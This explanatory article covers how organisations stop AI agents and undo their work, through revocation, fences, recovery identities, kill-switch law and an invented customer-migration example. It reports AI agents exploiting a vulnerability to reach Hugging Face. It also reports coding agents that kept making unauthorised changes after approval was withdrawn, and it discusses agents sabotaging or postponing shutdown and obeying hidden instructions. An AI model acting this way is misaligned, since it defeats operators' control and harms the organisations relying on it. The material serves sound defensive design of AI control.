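Okta acknowledges that its product for tracing agents' access covers applications under a single identity provider, and calls the cross-organisation case "an open industry problem". Until there is a common standard, a company that gives an outside agent access should be able to withdraw it without waiting for the agent's supplier, and should keep a list of what the agent could read.

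### Who may press the button, and what else stops

In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, practitioners raise objections that have little to do with tokens. One is that it may be unclear whether a supplier or a company's head of IT should shut down an agent that the supplier has built into the company's business software. Ray Wang of Constellation Research thinks people should be able to turn an agent off, but says, "It's not easy to do."

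Within a single company, the identity system determines who is technically able to revoke an agent's access. In Entra, disabling an agent requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role. In AWS, revocation requires permission to attach a policy to the agent's role. The company still has to decide whether the person on duty at night has that permission and may use it without waking a manager. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a security company, recommends credentials that expire by themselves, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry doesn't require anyone to make a decision, but it is too slow for most emergencies.

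The other main objection is that a shutdown may disrupt services people need. Microsoft warns in its documentation that blocking agent identities may make existing agents fail, break or degrade Microsoft products that assume those identities are available, and lead to help desk complaints about features that fail without an error message. It also warns that blocking may push teams to build agents under general application identities, where they are harder to find. An overly broad shutdown could therefore make the next one less effective.

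Better targeting can reduce much of this problem. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, advises listing all agents, dividing them into small groups, and giving each workload an identity that an administrator can limit or revoke. Microsoft lets customers first run a blocking policy in "report-only" mode, which shows what the policy would affect without blocking anything. A company that does this before an incident will know which services depend on the agents. Neither measure helps when cutting off an agent interrupts a job halfway through.

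Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security considers a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and to keep other people's agents out with ordinary security measures. Both matter because an operator cannot revoke access it never issued. For example, OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face in July 2026 by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button*.

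### Stops at the model or the machine

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to that incident with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to be able to block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after an incident, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department would have no direct control over the model, so the developer would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied.

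The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems offered to others, whereas the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January.

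Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He tells Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might also treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. The bill requires each order to be proportionate, so officials could start with one capability or a group of accounts. But shutting down the model is far too broad a response for a business with a single faulty agent, because it would also stop every other customer's agents. Disabling the faulty agent's identity affects only that agent and needs no government order.

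Another approach is to stop the machine. Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines any that leave their boundaries. Such a stop does not require knowing which credentials the agent holds, so it could contain an agent that has found somebody else's token. It cannot cancel a token the agent has already passed to a program on another machine, so the operator still needs revocation.

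## Stopping an agent and then undoing its work: order, authority and half-finished changes

Stopping an agent and undoing its work can interfere with each other. If the undo starts before the agent is stopped, the agent may repeat its mistake.

Stopping the agent first can cause trouble too. Revocation may interrupt a change halfway, leaving a customer's record in two systems or in neither. It also blocks any undo that runs under the agent's credential. For example, if RAC tried to cancel a flight with the revoked credential, the airline would refuse.

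Stopping the agent should still come first, but whoever undoes its changes needs separate authority. That person should work under a recovery identity that is never available to the agent. The recovery identity's permissions must not derive from the agent's, or revoking the agent's identity would disable the recovery identity too.

### The order of work

1. Revoke the agent's identity and fence the receiving systems, so that they refuse any later change under its authority.
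2. Copy the change log, the queues and the present state of each system to a place the agent cannot reach. Queue entries disappear as jobs run, so this can't wait.
3. Account for every job that a system accepted before its fence went up.
4. List the agent's changes from the receiving systems. The agent's own list may be wrong, so use it only as a cross-check.
5. Undo the changes under the recovery identity, starting with later changes that depend on earlier ones.
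6. Verify the result in the systems themselves.
7. Decide whether to give the agent a new identity.

The fence has to check authority at the moment a change is committed, because an agent may lose its authority while preparing the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, after which somebody withdraws the only approval. A service that checks only the release's version still publishes it and reports success, because the release has not changed. In a test with coding agents, such a service made all twelve changes to the live system that no longer had approval, while a service that rechecked approval in the same step as the change made none of them.

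Telling the agent about the withdrawal is less dependable. Prompt notices prevented nearly all unauthorised effects with GPT, Fable and Sonnet models but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly finished their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have looked up the change. The coding agents also kept working after a refusal. In eleven of twelve cases without a notice, they published to a staging system instead. Their instructions allowed this, but it shows why an operator should revoke the whole identity. An agent that loses one permission may keep making changes elsewhere while somebody is trying to undo the earlier ones.

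The operator also has to confirm that the stop worked. The Keycloak experiment showed that an acknowledgement is not enough. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, points out that a missing acknowledgement doesn't show that a system failed to receive the stop. The operator can check this by sending each system a harmless test request under the revoked identity.

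Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with shutting down agents during tests, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Instructions that the agent saved in shared memory may also lead another agent to resume the job. The operator needs to disable both the program and the saved instructions before relying on the stop.

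Accepted jobs may be unfinished even when the queue is empty. *When Does Authorization End?* found that NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or pending messages while work it has already handed out can still publish more messages. Step 3 therefore has to cover jobs that have left the queue but have not finished.

### An interrupted move of 300 customers

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to move one branch's 300 customers from an old system to a new one, but the agent picks the wrong branch. For each customer, it copies the data to the new system and then deletes the old copy. It moves most of the customers itself and queues some for a worker program that runs under a separate identity.

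An employee notices, and an administrator revokes the agent's identity at 14:00:00.

| State at 14:00:00 | Customers | In the old system | In the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 180 | No | Yes |
| Half done | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted in the queue | 40 | Yes | Not yet |
| Untouched | 78 | Yes | No |

Revocation interrupted two moves after the write but before the deletion, so those customers are in both systems. It did not stop the 40 queued jobs, because the worker that runs them does not use the agent's credential. Each job carries the number of the grant it came from, so both systems can use that number to refuse the agent's jobs while accepting the worker's other jobs.

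The old system should block the job's changes before the new one does. If the new system blocked them first, a carelessly written job might fail to write the new copy and then delete the old one anyway. With deletions blocked first, the worst result is another customer in both systems.

Suppose the old system's fence takes effect at 14:00:05 and the new system's at 14:00:07. By 14:00:05, the worker has completed 6 of the 40 jobs. In the next two seconds it writes one more copy but can't delete the original. The fences then block the other 33 jobs. The company now has 186 complete moves, 3 half-done ones, 33 blocked jobs and 78 untouched customers.

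**The 78 untouched customers** need no repair. The operator only has to confirm from the old system's log that the agent made no other change to them.

The 33 customers with refused jobs are also still in the old system. Somebody has to remove their jobs from the queue, or the worker may keep retrying them and succeed if an administrator later removes the fence.

The 3 customers whose move was half done only need their new copies removed. Finishing the move would be wrong because these customers belong in the old system. Before removing each copy, the operator should check that no employee has corrected it, since the correction would be lost.

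**The 186 complete moves** need two repairs each. The recovery program inserts the saved record into the old system and then removes the copy from the new one. This order reverses the newest step first and keeps every customer in at least one system throughout.

The program can restore 171 of the 186 customer records without help, because nobody has used them since the move. Employees have edited another 12 in the new system, so the undo rule leaves these for a person, who copies the corrections to the old system. The last 3 customers have placed orders in the new system. For each, an employee restores the customer's record in the old system, transfers the order and only then removes the new copy, because removing it first would leave the order without a customer.

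To verify the repair, a separate program with read-only access looks up all 300 customer numbers in both systems. The old system should match the copy made before the move, apart from the 12 corrections and 3 new orders, and the new system should contain none of the 300.

The mistake may have had consequences even if the result is clean. For example, employees of the other branch may have read the customers' details in the meantime. *When Does Authorization End?* counts a forbidden effect as a violation even if somebody later compensates for it, so the incident report should list such effects separately from the repairs.

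The changes made to 7 customers' records after 14:00:00 may also matter legally. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal controls that software can enforce, including a record of the interval between when an agent loses its legal authority and when it actually stops. The agent's actions in that interval may still bind the organisation or cause harm, and the organisation may have to show when it tried to stop them.

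### What happens if the undo starts before the queue closes

Suppose an employee skips the fences and starts the undo at 14:00:01. The program finds 180 complete moves and 2 half-done ones, repairs all 182 and reports success. The worker then processes the 40 queued jobs, which leaves the old system with 260 customers instead of 300, even though the undo correctly handled everything on its list.

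The undo can also make a customer disappear from both systems. Write (*o*, *n*) for the number of copies in the old and new systems:

- The worker writes a new copy of customer 212: (1, 0) becomes (1, 1).
- The undo program finds this copy and removes it: (1, 1) becomes (1, 0).
- The worker continues with its next instruction and deletes the old copy: (1, 0) becomes (0, 0).

Both programs followed their own rules. The customer would be in the new system if the worker had run alone, or in the old one if the fence had stopped the worker before the undo began. The change log should still contain the deleted record, so someone who notices the loss can restore the customer. The undo program will not detect the loss, because the deletion happened after it made its list.

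### Immediate and controlled stops

In the customer move, an immediate stop did little harm because it left only a few duplicates. But stopping an agent halfway through replacing the built-in software of a shop's card reader may leave the reader unable to start.

Machine designers face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting power to the moving parts immediately and a controlled stop, in which the power stays on until the machine stops. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning long after the power is cut, but a powered brake can stop it much sooner.

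For an agent, the choice depends on three costs. Let *h* be the cost of repairing the current step if it stops halfway, *f* the cost of repairing it if it finishes, and *w* the expected harm from anything else the agent does while it finishes. A controlled stop is better if:

*f* + *w* < *h*

Suppose a half-updated card reader costs 300 to replace (*h*), while reinstalling the old software after a finished update costs 10 (*f*). Finishing the update is better unless the expected harm in the meantime (*w*) exceeds 290. For a payment to a fraudster, *h* is close to zero and *f* may be the whole sum, so the stop should be immediate. *w* is also higher if the agent has been hijacked, because it may use the extra time to do something else.

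Blycha and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that shutting down an agent can be costly or impractical. One alternative is to restrict what the agent may do, on terms the parties agree in advance.

A serious objection to any delay in stopping an agent is that a faulty agent may never stop if it can postpone the stop by reporting that it is in the middle of something important. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics*, a self-published draft standard, requires a kill switch to take priority over every other governance operation and forbids anyone to defer it.

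This is a good reason not to consult the agent, but it doesn't rule out controlled stops. The company can decide beforehand how each task should stop and store that decision outside the agent. When the administrator presses the button, the stop begins at once, though some tasks get a few seconds to finish the current step. Deciding during the incident would often be too late. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale.

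A company's list of decisions might look like this:

| Task | Stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | Immediate | A finished payment may be impossible to recover |
| Moving customer records | Immediate | The worst likely result is a duplicate |
| Updating card readers | Finish the current reader, within 60 seconds | A half-updated reader may not start |
| Replacing the payment system | A fixed program switches the old system back on, within 5 minutes | The shop must be able to take payments |

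A gateway can carry out a controlled stop by allowing only the calls that finish the current step on one named device, then refusing those too once a time limit passes. This resembles the "narrow" option in Tallam's design, which also lets a system pause, modify or defer an agent's action instead of only allowing or denying it. If a task often needs finishing, it is safer to have a fixed program finish it under another identity, because this does not depend on the agent to complete the step properly.

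The unfinished step must also be unable to do anything other than what was approved. *When Does Authorization End?* describes an agent merging a reviewed code change on GitHub. GitHub's native interface can reject the merge if the code has changed since the review, so letting that merge finish is safe. The agent tool tested in the paper had no such check, and in a controlled run the merge included a different version of the code from the one reviewed.

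### The recovery identity and its limits

The recovery identity creates a new risk because, in the customer move, it needs permission to insert and delete customers in both systems. Someone who stole it could do more damage than the agent, and the damage would look like a repair. A recovery credential left within an agent's reach could be more dangerous than the token in the PocketOS incident.

The company should therefore keep the recovery identity disabled until an incident, store its credential away from any machine the agent can reach, and require a second person's approval to enable it. A firm with only one administrator could instead automatically alert the owner when someone enables the identity, although this is a weaker safeguard.

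The next limit is scope. Tallam calculates an agent's authority as the overlap of all the permissions in its chain of delegation, leaving out any that have expired:

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

The same calculation works for recovery. Suppose an administrator has permission to restore any customer, but the grant for this incident covers only the 189 customers in the complete and half-done groups and expires at 18:00. The recovery program then gets permission to restore only those 189, with the same deadline. It should also be able to write only the values saved in the change log, and not alter the log or delete backups.

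Even within this scope, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends authorising each action instead of trusting one broad credential. Santos-Grueiro's paper describes how to do this with an approval service that issues an expiring, single-use permission for one exact change. The receiving system uses up the permission in the same step as it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler authorisation check, so speed is not a reason to leave it out.

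Each approval should also name the version of the record it covers. Suppose a manager approves removing a customer's new copy at version 7, and an employee then corrects the address, creating version 8. Santos-Grueiro shows that checking separately for a valid approval and a current version could let the removal through, because the approval is still valid and version 8 is current. The system has to check that somebody approved removing version 8.

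A cap on the total number of changes limits the damage if the recovery program itself is faulty. In the example, the automatic part needs two operations for each of 171 customers and one for each of the 3 half-done ones:

2 × 171 + 3 = 345

The system should stop a program that attempts a 346th operation, because nobody planned that operation. The cap is easy to choose here because the list of changes is complete. For agents in general, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions as one of two main unsolved problems.

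Finally, the operator has to make sure that the recovery permissions end. *Lingering Authority* (2026) compares a system that closes temporary permissions after use with an otherwise identical one that leaves them open. Both completed the same tasks and made the same decisions until the first system closed the permissions. A successful recovery therefore does not show whether its permissions are still usable, so the operator has to test them separately.

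Tight limits on the recovery identity's permissions can delay a recovery. If nobody included permission to transfer orders, the 3 customers with new orders stay in the wrong system until somebody grants it. A company can find most of these gaps by rehearsing, but an unusual incident will still need an administrator who can add permissions. This is slower than giving the recovery identity full access from the start, but for most businesses the delay is reasonable because it avoids giving one identity permanent access to everything.

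### Whether to give the agent a new identity

Before the agent returns, the company should check that nothing from the old job is still open. Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) offers a way to organise this check. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee sorts the evidence into authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and compares it with the operator's declared requirements. For the customer move, the company could check that no credential still works, no job is running, no order or reservation remains open, and no stray copies or scheduled tasks are left. Zhu and Wang note that checking the evidence is separate from carrying out the shutdown, so a company needs both.

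If the agent comes back, it should have a new identity. Re-enabling the old one might make forgotten tokens and jobs valid again. With a new one, the old fences can stay in place, and the log separates the agent's new changes from its old ones. Its permissions should depend on what went wrong. If it misread the name of a branch, it may need only a clearer instruction and a limit on how many customers it can move at once, but if it followed a hidden instruction, it should stay off until somebody has found and removed that instruction, because a new identity would not stop the agent from obeying it again.

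If the company does not plan to restart the agent, it can decommission it. The Australian government's *Decommission* guidance includes removing logs, but the company should wait until someone has verified the repair and saved copies of the logs elsewhere, because a customer may report a missing order weeks later.
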